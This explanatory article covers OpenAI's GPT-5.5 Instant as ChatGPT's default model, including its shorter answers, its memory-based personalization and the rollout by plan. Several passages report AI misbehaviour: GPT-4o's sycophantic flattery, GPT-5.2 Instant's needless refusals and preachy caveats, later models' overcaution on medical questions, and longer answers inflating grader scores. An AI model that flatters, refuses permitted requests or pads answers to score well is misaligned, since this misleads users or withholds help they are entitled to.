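# GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT: clearer answers, more personalization, and how users received them

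## ChatGPT's default model and the release of 5 May 2026

OpenAI made its language model GPT-5.5 Instant the default in its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 5 May 2026. The default model answers when a user has not picked another. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), called the Instant line the "daily driver" of hundreds of millions of people. It promised them answers that would be more accurate, shorter and clearer, and also more personal, because the model would make better use of earlier conversations, uploaded files and, for users who had connected it, Gmail. Newer models replaced it as the default in August 2026, as OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

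### Instant and Thinking models

In the spring of 2026, ChatGPT ran on two main kinds of model: Instant models, which begin answering almost at once, and Thinking models, which first reason through the problem at length, which takes time and computing power. Thurrott's *OpenAI Starts Rolling Out New GPT-5.5 Instant Model and Memory Sources* explains that ChatGPT defaults to Instant because OpenAI tunes these models for short waits and efficiency. The Decoder noted that the strongest reasoning models often take several minutes to reply and that most users do not want to wait.

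In its help page, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, OpenAI recommends Instant for everyday questions, how-to instructions and translation, and Thinking for harder tasks. On the free plan, Instant can process about 16,000 tokens at once (a token is a word or part of one), while Thinking can process 256,000 or more when a paying user selects it manually.

The line between Instant and Thinking is less sharp than the names suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, states that the company deploys GPT-5.5 Instant at a low reasoning effort. The model can therefore reason for longer than it does in ordinary use. Even at a very high setting, it scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so the two are different models as well as different settings.

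The model a person gets in ChatGPT depends partly on what they pay. Besides the free plan, OpenAI sells a cheap plan called Go, Plus at $20 a month and the more expensive Pro, along with plans for organizations. ChatGPT used to send some difficult questions to a Thinking model automatically on every plan. OpenAI ended this for Free and Go users on 11 December 2025, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, and they then got Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said it wanted to maximize choice. The Decoder attributed the change to impatience with slow answers and pointed out that Instant was also the cheapest model in the series to run. The change made the quality of Instant's answers more important, because free users with hard medical or legal questions would now rely on it unless they knew to choose another model.

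Small matters of style also deserve attention in a default model because a habit that looks trivial in one answer, such as closing with an offer of more help, recurs in the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, few of whom asked for it. On launch day, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) warned that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone, accuracy or memory can provoke a backlash. Since December 2025, users have been able to ask in the settings for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. But these controls help only people who know about them and care enough to look, and everyone else gets the style OpenAI considers a good default.

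### From GPT-4o to more restrained models

OpenAI had already learned how strongly people react to a change in ChatGPT's style. GPT-4o, the default model until August 2025, had a warm and lively style that many users loved, but it also tended to flatter. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o on 29 April 2025 because of sycophancy, meaning that the model agreed with users too readily.

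When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying subscribers after loud protests. Some people had grown attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) gave a similar account when it announced the model's final withdrawal in January. Some subscribers had said that they needed more time to move their creative work to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

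OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, justifying the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if the 0.1% refers to all users, it understates the model's popularity among people who could select it. With several hundred million users, 0.1% would also still be several hundred thousand people.

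The models that followed flattered less, and drew the opposite complaint. Summarizing a Business Insider report, DigitalToday wrote that some users found the newer models rigid and overcautious, and less forthcoming than before on medical questions and requests for advice. OpenAI kept adjusting. Its release notes list seven changes to the style of the Instant models in just under six months:

| Date | Model or update | Change of style that OpenAI announced |
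|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | More conversational |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Same warm tone, with the important information placed first |
| 22 January 2026 | Update to GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February 2026 | Update to GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer dead ends, caveats and pronouncements |
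| 16 March 2026 | Update to GPT-5.3 Instant | Less teaser-style phrasing |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More concise, with less formatting and fewer emojis |

The two updates to GPT-5.2 Instant came 19 days apart and seem to have conflicting aims. OpenAI may have used the second to fix an overcorrection in the first. Another possibility is that users want "conversational" answers in some conversations and "measured" ones in others, and a single default has trouble providing both.

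### GPT-5.3 Instant, the baseline

OpenAI measured GPT-5.5 Instant against GPT-5.3 Instant. In its announcement of the earlier model, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely and could sound preachy on sensitive topics. Its tone could also come across as "cringe", with unwarranted assumptions about what the user felt and lines such as "Stop. Take a breath." GPT-5.3 Instant was supposed to cut such refusals, along with needless caveats and overly declarative phrasing.

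OpenAI illustrated the difference with pairs of answers. In one, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant opens with what it cannot help with, proposes several safer versions of the task, and only then gets to the physics. GPT-5.3 Instant agrees at once, lists the details it needs (draw weight, arrow mass, distance) and works through an example: an arrow leaving the bow at 91 metres per second would fly about 845 metres without air resistance, but realistically 200 to 350 metres.

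Another pair of answers shows less improvement than OpenAI's commentary implies. A user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant begins by assuring the user that they are not broken, and OpenAI praises GPT-5.3 Instant for skipping that line. Yet the newer answer also starts with reassurance, saying that there isn't usually anything wrong with people who struggle to date there. It has nine numbered headings, up from six in the older answer, and closes by offering "a sharper take". In the same announcement, GPT-5.3 Instant ends a sombre poem about a retiring mailman with a mailbox emoji. OpenAI chose these examples, so they cannot show how often the model behaved this way, but they do show that long, heavily formatted answers were still normal enough in March for OpenAI to present them as improvements.

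OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.3 Instant hallucinated (presented false statements as fact) less often than earlier models. On questions about medicine, law and finance, its hallucination rate was 26.8% lower with web search and 19.7% lower without it. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the rate was 22.5% lower with web search and 9.6% lower without it. The company acknowledged remaining problems, including a style that could sound stilted or overly literal in languages such as Japanese and Korean.

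The evidence of complaints about GPT-5.3 Instant comes mainly from OpenAI's responses to them. Thirteen days after releasing the model, OpenAI updated it to reduce teasers, which are closing lines that begin "If you want…" or hint at a surprising fact without stating it. Later, in the X post introducing GPT-5.5 Instant, reproduced by ForkLog (2026), OpenAI described the new model as more concise, "which we heard you wanted". This indicates that some users had complained about length, but OpenAI didn't say in the post how many.

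OpenAI never released a GPT-5.4 Instant. It released GPT-5.4 only as a Thinking model, on 5 March. GPT-5.5, which followed in April, was also a Thinking model and, according to NDTV, was only for paying customers. OpenAI calls it GPT-5.5 Thinking in its system card to distinguish it from the Instant model released in May. DigitalToday reported that users who missed GPT-4o had warmed to "GPT-5.5", but it was drawing on an article of 1 May, four days before GPT-5.5 Instant came out, so that praise was for a different model.

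In the system card's comparisons, OpenAI used the latest version of each older model, so those models' scores can differ slightly from the ones it published when they were released.

### What ChatGPT could already use about a person

ChatGPT already had several ways to personalize answers before May 2026. They differ in who writes the information they use and how easily the user can see it.

The oldest and most transparent personalization feature is custom instructions, where users write in the settings who they are or how they want ChatGPT to respond. Since 7 November 2025, any edit has applied immediately to every conversation, including old ones.

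Saved memories are short facts that ChatGPT stores about the user, such as that they are vegetarian. Users can view, edit and delete them. The list used to fill up, and in October 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT manage it automatically for Plus and Pro subscribers. ChatGPT kept some memories at the top and moved others to the background, based on factors such as how recent a detail was and how often the user talked about the topic. Users could override the ranking or switch it off.

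ChatGPT can also search a user's past chats, which are a much larger and messier record than a list of facts. Few people remember everything they have typed in them. In January 2026, OpenAI made the search better at finding specific details for Plus and Pro subscribers, and began to show any past chat used in an answer as a source the user could open.

Connected apps are outside accounts, such as Gmail, Slack or Google Drive, that a user allows ChatGPT to read. Unlike the other methods, they hold material the user never typed into ChatGPT, including messages written by other people. From March 2026, ChatGPT also automatically kept a library of the documents that Plus, Pro and Business users uploaded, so that they could ask about them in later conversations.

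In OpenAI's dating example, GPT-5.3 Instant already does some of this. The user asks a one-line question, yet the model mentions their upcoming move to New York and comments on how they usually talk about relationships. It presumably took both from stored context. Users who preferred to avoid this could open a temporary chat, which neither uses nor adds to ChatGPT's memory.

### The terms of release

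OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.5 Instant to all ChatGPT users on 5 May, and ForkLog reported that everyone would have it within two days. Plus and Pro subscribers on the web got the stronger personalization first. Developers could use the new model through OpenAI's API under the name "chat-latest". The previous model was called "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" there, so developers could no longer tell from the name which model was answering.

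Paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months through the model configuration settings, but free users could not. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI had promised people ample space to evaluate a new model and give feedback, and CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5* called it debatable whether this rollout had honoured that promise. The criticism seems fair with regard to free users, who could not compare the two models side by side or go back to the old one. However, the rollout began for everyone on the same day, whereas paying customers had received GPT-5.1 first.

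Free access still had limits, which varied with demand and individual use, while Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours. When users reached their limit, ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model, which was GPT-5.3 Instant Mini until 6 July. A heavy user in May or June could therefore get answers from both GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant Mini in one afternoon.

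## What OpenAI meant by clearer answers

OpenAI mostly used "clearer" to mean shorter and less cluttered. In the launch announcement, it promised that GPT-5.5 Instant would be less verbose, ask fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and do less overformatting, which means using more headings, bullet points, bold type or emojis than an answer needs. It singled out "gratuitous emojis" as a source of clutter. OpenAI also promised to keep the substance of the answers and the warmth and personality that people enjoyed in ChatGPT.

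9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant update to make ChatGPT smarter with fewer emoji* pointed out that OpenAI had promised two months earlier that GPT-5.3 Instant would make ChatGPT less cringe, whereas the new model was about accuracy and concision. A model that sounds less preachy can still overformat its answers, for example by using nine headings in an answer about dating in San Francisco.

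Axios quoted OpenAI as saying that the new model "matches the scale of the task". That is a more ambitious aim than shortening every answer. Someone who asks how many grams there are in an ounce wants a number, while someone weighing up two job offers may well want a page and a table. A model that wrote 30% less would do little for the first person and might leave out details the second needs. In OpenAI's algebra example, GPT-5.5 Instant continues past the point where GPT-5.3 Instant stops, which is consistent with this aim.

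### Why clutter matters

Extra length takes time and attention, because readers can't tell which sentences they could have skipped until they have read them. People who get too short an answer can ask for more, but people who get too long an answer have already spent the time reading it. This is probably the best argument for a concise default, although people can only ask for what they know is missing. Leaving out a warning about a drug interaction, for example, does the reader much more harm than a few extra seconds of reading.

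Headings and bullet points can make a 150-word answer harder to read, though they help people find things in a long document. They take up more of the screen, so people on phones have to scroll. Bullets give every point the same visual weight, so readers have to work out which matters most. Lists also often leave out words like "because" and "unless" that would explain how the points relate.

A follow-up question is useful when ChatGPT needs the reply to give a good answer, as when a parent asks about a dose of medicine without giving the child's weight. If ChatGPT has already answered, a question at the end makes users wonder whether they have missed something, and those who reply have to type, wait and read again. Emojis take almost no time to read. The main problem with them is tone, as with the mailbox emoji at the end of the poem about the retiring mailman, though users also have to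 delete them before pasting the text into a work email.

In a passage about health tests in its system card, OpenAI touched on one possible cause of long-windedness. Graders in these tests compare each answer with a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. OpenAI warned that long answers can raise scores without making a model more useful or safer, and that unnecessary length can make answers less useful to readers. A company that used such scores to choose between versions of a model could unintentionally end up with a wordy one.

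### The talkative coworker

OpenAI's main example of the new style is a casual question, typed in lower case, about how to tell a coworker to "quit yapping all the time". OpenAI printed both models' answers without commentary in the Swedish version of the announcement. In the Malay version, it also labelled them and explained which one it preferred.

Both answers open with a joke about the user's wording. GPT-5.3 Instant's is a warning about a "workplace cold war" with a grinning emoji, while GPT-5.5 Instant's is a warning about "workplace enemies" without one. Each answer then gives five lines the user could say, followed by general advice. The table shows the word count for each part of both answers, excluding the emoji, numbering and bullets.

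| Part of the answer | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 38 | 35 |
| Labels and situations for the five options | 36 | 15 |
| The five lines to say | 88 | 65 |
| Comments after the options | 35 | 0 |
| General advice | 33 | 27 |
| Closing | 28 | 23 |
| Total | 258 | 165 |

The newer answer is 93 words (36%) shorter. The largest reduction comes from dropping the comments that GPT-5.3 Instant attached to every option. Some add very little, such as "Still professional, but clearer." The first comment is more useful because it explains that the line works by presenting the problem as the user's workload, not the coworker's behaviour. A user who understands that can write other lines. GPT-5.5 Instant keeps this explanation but gives it only once, in the general advice, where it applies to all five options.

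GPT-5.5 Instant replaced headings with bullet points more than it reduced the amount of formatting. GPT-5.3 Instant used five numbered headings, a sixth heading for "What not to do" and three bullet points. GPT-5.5 Instant used no headings but eight bullet points, five of which begin with a label such as "Gentle". The result is more compact, but may not suit readers who dislike bullet points. OpenAI seems to have thought the model's style still needed work. It updated the model on 28 May to produce fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*.

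GPT-5.3 Instant's answer ends with an offer beginning "If you want", the kind of ending that OpenAI had already tried to reduce in March. If the user describes the coworker, ChatGPT will write a line to suit. The user has to type more, but the offer usefully distinguishes senior coworkers from peers. GPT-5.5 Instant's answer ends with the remark that many chronic yappers act from "momentum, not malice". It leaves out rank, which matters a good deal if the line is "I'm gonna stop you there because I need to get back to this."

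The most important thing GPT-5.5 Instant's answer cuts is any request for lasting change. The user has a coworker who talks all the time, and two of the lines GPT-5.3 Instant suggests ask the coworker to keep chats shorter during the day and conversations focused on work. GPT-5.5 Instant's lines only get the user out of a particular conversation, or through a particular day or meeting. The model then advises the user to be consistent because people learn boundaries quickly. That may well work, and some people would find it easier than asking a colleague to change. But the user asked how to tell the coworker to stop, and the older answer comes closer to answering that.

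GPT-5.5 Instant also dropped explicit warnings against telling coworkers they talk too much, apologizing at length, or relying on hints. It added a line for people who monologue in meetings and advice to interrupt early instead of suffering "silently for 20 minutes".

OpenAI conceded part of this in its commentary. It called the GPT-5.3 Instant answer more complete, especially in its section on what not to do, but somewhat overbuilt for a casual request. It preferred the new answer because it was informal and practical in tone, gave usable lines for different situations, and treated the problem as one of boundaries rather than the coworker's personality. The last two are hardly differences, since the older answer also has lines for different situations and opens with advice to avoid making things personal. And if the older answer was more complete, the promise to cut length "without losing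 substance" was too strong for OpenAI's own example, and it would have been more accurate to promise to cut substance that most people wouldn't miss.

At a normal reading speed of 240 words a minute, GPT-5.3 Instant's answer takes about 65 seconds to read and GPT-5.5 Instant's takes about 41. The gain is much smaller for someone who just wants one thing to say, because the first usable line comes after 43 words in the older answer and after 36 in the newer one, a difference of less than two seconds. The older answer also marks its first option as the "most reliable", so a hurried reader could stop there, while the newer one leaves the choice to the user.

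Across all of ChatGPT's users, though, small savings add up. If 100 million people each saved 20 seconds a day, the total would be more than 550,000 hours a day. This assumes that they read answers to the end, which many presumably don't.

### Keeping the warmth

OpenAI described its aims for tone in two slightly different ways. In the announcement, it spoke of keeping ChatGPT's existing warmth. In the launch post on X that ForkLog reproduced, it promised a "warmer, more natural tone", which implies that the old model had not been warm enough. Either aim conflicts somewhat with concision, because reassurance, jokes and friendly offers add words.

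In the coworker answer, GPT-5.5 Instant gets some of its warmth from informal words like "gonna" and "yappers", which add no length. It also spends 23 words on a closing remark about momentum and malice that the user didn't need, but the remark is kind to the coworker and may calm an irritated user. OpenAI presented this as a model answer, so it evidently did not want to cut everything that wasn't strictly necessary.

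How much of this to keep is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI had not settled it at launch. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* that the company released another update on 24 June, this time to make the model "more fun to talk to".

### Where the 30% figure comes from

Some press coverage treated the coworker example as a general measurement. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* (2026), the model uses roughly 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines to make the same point. Tom's Guide's *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant* was more careful. It attributed to OpenAI the claim that the model uses roughly 30% fewer words "in certain scenarios", and the reviewer said this matched their own experience.

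Both percentages describe only the coworker example. They appear in OpenAI's commentary directly under the two answers, and the rest of that commentary is about those answers. The line counts confirm this. Without blank lines, the older answer has 24 lines and the newer one has 17, a reduction of 29.2%.

The figure for words is harder to reproduce. The count in the table gives a cut of 36%, and a cruder count that treats bullets and free-standing dashes as words still gives 33%. OpenAI may have used a different counting method or a slightly different version of the answers. The published versions differ in at least one detail: the user's question has a typing error in the Swedish version but not in the Malay one. OpenAI's figure understates the cut in this example.

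The figure can't show how much shorter the model's answers became on average, because it comes from a single example. OpenAI picked a chatty question on which the old model's answer had plenty to trim. On the health tests in the system card, GPT-5.5 Instant wrote longer answers than GPT-5.3 Instant.

### How OpenAI produced the new style

OpenAI said much more about the result than about the method. The training section of its system card lists the sources of the data, which were the public internet, partner companies, and material that users, human trainers and researchers supplied or created. It also covers the filters OpenAI used to improve data quality and to remove harmful content and some personal information. OpenAI does not explain in that section how it got the model to write less.

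OpenAI could have shortened the model's answers in several ways, which can go wrong differently. It could have asked people to compare answers and trained the model towards the ones they chose, but people sometimes choose a long, neatly formatted answer because it looks thorough. It could have penalized length automatically during training, but a crude penalty applies equally to useful caveats and empty phrases, so the model may learn to drop both. Or it could have left the model unchanged and begun each conversation with an instruction to be brief, which is the easiest method to reverse if users complain. OpenAI may also have combined these methods.

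OpenAI's advice to developers suggests that instructions can shape much of a model's style. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, which covers GPT-5.5 and not the Instant model specifically, recommends that developers who want a more expressive product explicitly ask for warmth, curiosity or humour in a short block of text. It also warns against using personality to make up for unclear goals. One of its sample instructions asks for "a real point of view rather than merely mirroring the user", which guards against sycophancy as well as setting a style. Other OpenAI documentation advises developers moving to GPT-5.5 to start with minimal instructions, then adjust verbosity and output format, checking the results against representative examples.

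Besides responding to complaints about length, OpenAI ran online experiments with the model. In the system card, it reports only the safety results, which showed no increase in undesirable responses concerning self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Such experiments could also measure whether people needed to ask fewer clarifying questions, rated the answers more highly or used ChatGPT more. These measures can conflict, because someone who quickly gets a complete answer and closes the app has been well served but spends less time in conversation. OpenAI did not disclose which measures it used to decide that the new answers were clearer.

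## How the model uses past chats, files and Gmail

OpenAI's other main promise for GPT-5.5 Instant was that it would make better use of what people had already told ChatGPT, so they would have to repeat themselves less often. OpenAI expected this to help most with tailored suggestions and plans, and with resuming unfinished work. Context about the user can also make answers shorter, because the model can leave out options that don't apply.

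### From question to personalized answer

OpenAI has described the process only in outline. ChatGPT first determines whether personal context would improve the answer. It doesn't search a user's history every time, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late October 2026. Since 22 April, a feature called Fast answers has handled common factual questions, such as which football team has won the most Super Bowls, without using memory or past chats. Users can switch it off if they always want personalized answers.

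When context seems useful, ChatGPT can draw on past chats in two ways. It can use notes about the user, which it condenses from those chats in the background before the user asks anything. It can also search old conversations when a question arrives. The notes suit lasting facts, such as where someone lives, while a search can find a detail like the name of a hotel the user rejected in March. For Plus and Pro subscribers, ChatGPT may also use files in their library and emails in a connected Gmail account.

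ChatGPT then adds the relevant information to the new conversation, much as it adds custom instructions, and the model reads it along with the question, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a help page from around the time of the launch. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to use memories when it writes web search queries, so a search for restaurants might include the user's city or the word "vegetarian". A wrong memory can therefore lead the model to the wrong pages.

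Most of these features predate GPT-5.5 Instant. ChatGPT began drawing on past chats in April 2025. In August 2025, it began consulting connected Gmail accounts automatically, without users having to select Gmail each time. In May 2026, OpenAI claimed that the model was better at deciding when to personalize and at using the context it found, and that it searched past conversations faster. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* reported that the model also searched files and Gmail faster, which OpenAI had not claimed.

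ChatGPT has to judge how much to personalize. With too little personalization, users have to explain their situation again, while too much may lead ChatGPT to mention their marathon training when they ask how to boil eggs. The right amount is sometimes hard to judge. In OpenAI's dating example, some people would find GPT-5.3 Instant's remark about the move to New York perceptive, and others would find it intrusive.

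OpenAI gave percentages for the reduction in factual errors but not for the improvement in personalization. It didn't explain how the model decides that context would help, how many chats it searches or how much of an email it reads. It also didn't say whether the personalization gains came from the model or the software around it. The rollout suggests that the software contributed, because free users got the new model on 5 May but waited about five weeks for the better personalization.

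### The tea-shop example

OpenAI illustrated the change with an example in which a user asks, "What new tea place should I try?" GPT-5.3 Instant recommends seven places. GPT-5.5 Instant recommends four, none of which appears in the older answer. The table lists the personal facts that GPT-5.5 Instant seems to have used.

| Personal fact | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Often goes to Asha Tea House | Leaves Asha out and presents the top pick, Ceré Tea, as the next step after it |
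| Seems to prefer clean-tasting Taiwanese and high-mountain teas | Suggests Song Tea & Ceramics for a serious tasting, and lighter oolongs at Ceré |
| Seems less keen on sugary boba (bubble tea) | Steers towards less-sweet drinks |
| Likes matcha and hojicha (roasted green tea) | Adds Stonemill Matcha, a Japanese café |
| Goes climbing | Recommends Ceré as a place to relax afterwards |
| Lives in or near San Francisco | Suggests local shops, including Tea Rex in the Mission district |

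The visits to Asha make the biggest difference because they help clarify whether "new" means recently opened or new to the user. GPT-5.3 Instant's answer leans towards recent openings, with a reference to the "new SF tea scene" and Heytea listed first as a "new-ish" option. GPT-5.5 Instant's answer suggests shops that could become the user's next favourite, which is much easier with information about the current one. However, nothing in the answer indicates that the model checked whether the user had already been to the four shops it suggests.

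In its commentary, OpenAI credited GPT-5.3 Instant only with taking account of the user's city. The older model seems to have used more than that, since it recommended a café called Tadaima as somewhere to "decompress after climbing". The user didn't mention climbing in the question, but both models did in their answers, so both probably had that fact. Each used it for little more than a remark about atmosphere. The main improvement is that GPT-5.5 Instant used the user's habits and tastes to choose the shops.

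Some of those tastes are guesses. The model writes that the user "seem to prefer" clean high-mountain teas, but the user may never have said so. OpenAI attributed the better answer to past chats and "relevant connected data" but didn't say where any particular fact came from. The user might have mentioned Asha in a chat, or ChatGPT might have found receipts in Gmail. GPT-5.5 Instant also ends with a choice for "tomorrow", although the user didn't specify a day. It may have taken the day from another conversation or made it up.

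Basing recommendations on past tastes also narrows their range. GPT-5.5 Instant recommends even its "wildcard", Stonemill Matcha, as a strong fit for the user's taste profile. Someone who wants a change from their usual tea might do better with GPT-5.3 Instant's list, which runs from fruit tea with cheese foam to a shop that teaches beginners.

Personal context matters more when the wrong choice won't work at all. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June article about memory, gives the example of a user who asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist of flashes, triggers and cables, and the user has to work out which are compatible. With memory, it has details of the user's camera, waterproof housing and both types of flash, so it recommends a particular trigger for one of the flashes and warns that probably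 no single trigger would fully support both. OpenAI didn't say which model produced these answers.

### Memory sources

Along with the new model, OpenAI introduced memory sources, which show users the stored context used to personalize an answer. On the web, users open the list by clicking a Sources icon under the answer. It can include saved memories, past chats and custom instructions, and Plus and Pro subscribers may also see library files and emails from a connected Gmail account. The feature works with all ChatGPT models, so subscribers who went back to GPT-5.3 Instant could still use it. Memory sources extended the display of past chats that OpenAI had introduced for Plus and Pro in January.

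Depending on the type of source, users can open a chat, file or email from the list, correct or delete a saved memory, delete a chat, or mark an item as relevant or not relevant. Thurrott reported that users can correct or delete saved memories in ChatGPT's side panel. Users can fix one saved memory without changing the others, but for a past chat the help page lists only deletion of the whole conversation. The page also doesn't cover how marking something as "not relevant" affects later answers.

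OpenAI warned at launch that the list might not show every factor that shaped an answer. For example, it might show some of the most relevant past chats and omit others that ChatGPT had searched and used. OpenAI promised to make the list more comprehensive over time, but still gave the same general warning in October.

ChatGPT probably used any chat that appears on the list. But if an answer contains an odd assumption and the list shows no source for it, the user can't tell whether ChatGPT used an unlisted chat or guessed.

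When a user shares a conversation, the recipients see the answer but not the memory sources. Anyone with a link to the tea conversation would learn that the user climbs and is a regular at Asha Tea House.

### The memory summary

On 4 June, a month after the launch, OpenAI began changing how ChatGPT's memory worked. Until then, ChatGPT had relied partly on saved memories, which it wrote only during a conversation and usually in response to a strong cue, such as "remember I’m traveling to Singapore in July." These entries went out of date. Since April 2025, ChatGPT had also processed past chats in the background, which OpenAI calls "dreaming". The June system relies mainly on an improved version of this process, which can change "You’re going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

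In an example from OpenAI, a user who has returned to California asks for take-out that is still open. Without such updates, ChatGPT suggests 24-hour restaurants in Singapore. With the new memory, it suggests places near the user's home. OpenAI also doubled the memory's capacity for Plus and Pro subscribers.

The new system includes a memory summary, a page where users can read and correct the highlights of what ChatGPT knows about them and say which topics it should bring up. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* explained that OpenAI designed the summary to complement memory sources. The summary describes the user in general, while memory sources relate to a particular answer.

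The summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT remembers, including details that are less relevant or that OpenAI considers unsuitable for the summary. The older list shows individual entries instead. The change should make ChatGPT's memory more up to date, but it also makes it harder to inspect in full. Where the option is available, people can switch back to the older list in the settings.

### What each control stops

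Users can limit personalization in several ways, most of which leave something behind. The table gives the rules as of late October 2026.

| Control | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a chat | Future use of that conversation | Any separate saved memory created from it |
| Deleting a saved memory | Future use of that entry | Mentions of the same fact in past chats |
| "Don't mention this again" | Some or all future mentions | The original chat, file or email |
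| Turning off "Reference chat history" | Personalization from past chats | The chats themselves and all saved memories |
| Turning off Memory | Personalization from memory | Past chats, which ChatGPT may use to create new memories if the user turns Memory back on |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | The same, and it also deletes the memories shown in the summary | Past chats |
| Disconnecting an app | Future access to the app | Past conversations that used its content |
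| Unpersonalized temporary chat | Use of memory, custom instructions and connected apps in that chat, and the creation of new memories from it | Existing memories, which regular chats can still use |

When a user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT has learned from past chats to be deleted within 30 days. Turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off the use of chat history, but the saved memories stay in the account until the user deletes them.

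A user may have to delete a single fact from several places to remove it completely. Around the time of the launch, OpenAI told users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they had first shared the information. By October, it was telling them to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, library files and connected apps. If the tea drinker wanted ChatGPT to forget Asha Tea House, they might have to delete a saved memory about it, several conversations and an uploaded list of favourite cafés. Disconnecting Gmail would stop ChatGPT from finding receipts there, but any old chat that quoted one would still contain it. OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

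On 27 August, OpenAI began letting users personalize temporary chats with existing memories, custom instructions and connected apps. Temporary chats are still unpersonalized by default, and users have to choose which kind they want before the conversation starts. Neither kind creates new memories, but if the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular one that ChatGPT can draw on later.

Since 18 June, people who want to keep Gmail connected have been able to set ChatGPT to ask every time before it uses a connected app. They can also have it ask only before it makes changes, but it could still read their email for context. For work on a sensitive subject, a user can put chats in a project with project-only memory, which keeps information from passing between the project and other chats.

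OpenAI may use limited context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations, even when Memory is off or the user is in a temporary chat. A separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", controls whether OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models. Someone who turns off personalization for privacy reasons would also need to check that setting.

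### The rollout by plan

Better personalization reached users in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Users | What they began to receive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Plus and Pro, on the web | Better use of past chats, files and connected Gmail |
| 5 May | All consumer plans, on the web | Memory sources |
| By 27 May | Go | Better personalization |
| 4 June | Plus and Pro in the United States | The new memory system and memory summary |
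| By 9 June | Free | Better personalization, with a reduced set of past chats |
| 25 June | Business | The new memory system, memory summary and sources |

OpenAI said that both the personalization and memory sources would come to mobile "soon" after the launch. The date for Go comes from the Japanese version of the announcement, where OpenAI wrote on 27 May that the rollout to Go was under way and Free would follow. By the time Free users got the improvements announced in May, American subscribers were already moving to the next memory system.

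OpenAI did not disclose how many past chats ChatGPT could draw on when answering Free users, or why it set a limit. Cost is a likely reason, because the model has to process whatever ChatGPT retrieves. Another may be that long extracts from old chats would leave less room for the current chat within Instant's context limit on the free plan.

Users who reached their message limit and were switched to the smaller fallback model could also lose some of the benefit. OpenAI said the fallback it introduced in July, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, showed stronger personalization in testing.

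The rollout was slower for organizations. OpenAI said at launch that Business and Enterprise would get the improvements "in the coming weeks". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) says the Business rollout began on 25 June, seven weeks after the launch. The new memory system is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces for regulated industries, though administrators can make it available. OpenAI's agreement with these customers on handling patient data doesn't cover the feature, so OpenAI tells them not to enter protected health information when they use it.

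OpenAI warned in the announcement that some sources of personal context might not be available in every region. When it brought the use of past chats to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland in 2025, it left the feature off by default. A subscriber in Paris who never turned it on could therefore get more generic answers than one in San Francisco on the same plan. OpenAI also left these countries out of the first rollout of the file library in March 2026. On 14 May, it extended the library to Free and Go users, including those in the European Economic Area.

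## How reviewers and users reacted

Reviewers who tried GPT-5.5 Instant in its first days liked it, mainly because its answers were shorter. Users who missed older models were harder to please, and some users who liked it at first later found it flat and evasive. Some users were uneasy about how much ChatGPT seemed to remember, while others wanted it to remember more.

### Launch-day reviews

Amanda Caswell of Tom's Guide tried the model on the day it came out and found its answers consistently tighter. When she asked for quick feedback, she no longer got "a mini essay", but the model still went into depth when that made sense. She didn't say how many prompts she used or describe a side-by-side comparison with GPT-5.3 Instant.

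Caswell described only one test, a maths problem. The model began with a wrong approach but corrected itself before finishing. Caswell thought older versions would have stuck to the mistake. But in OpenAI's algebra example, GPT-5.3 Instant also approves a solution and then recognises that it doesn't work, although it stops before finding the user's error. Caswell may have seen a real improvement, but catching a mistake mid-answer was not new. She also told readers that they could now check answers with less scepticism, but one problem is too little evidence for that advice.

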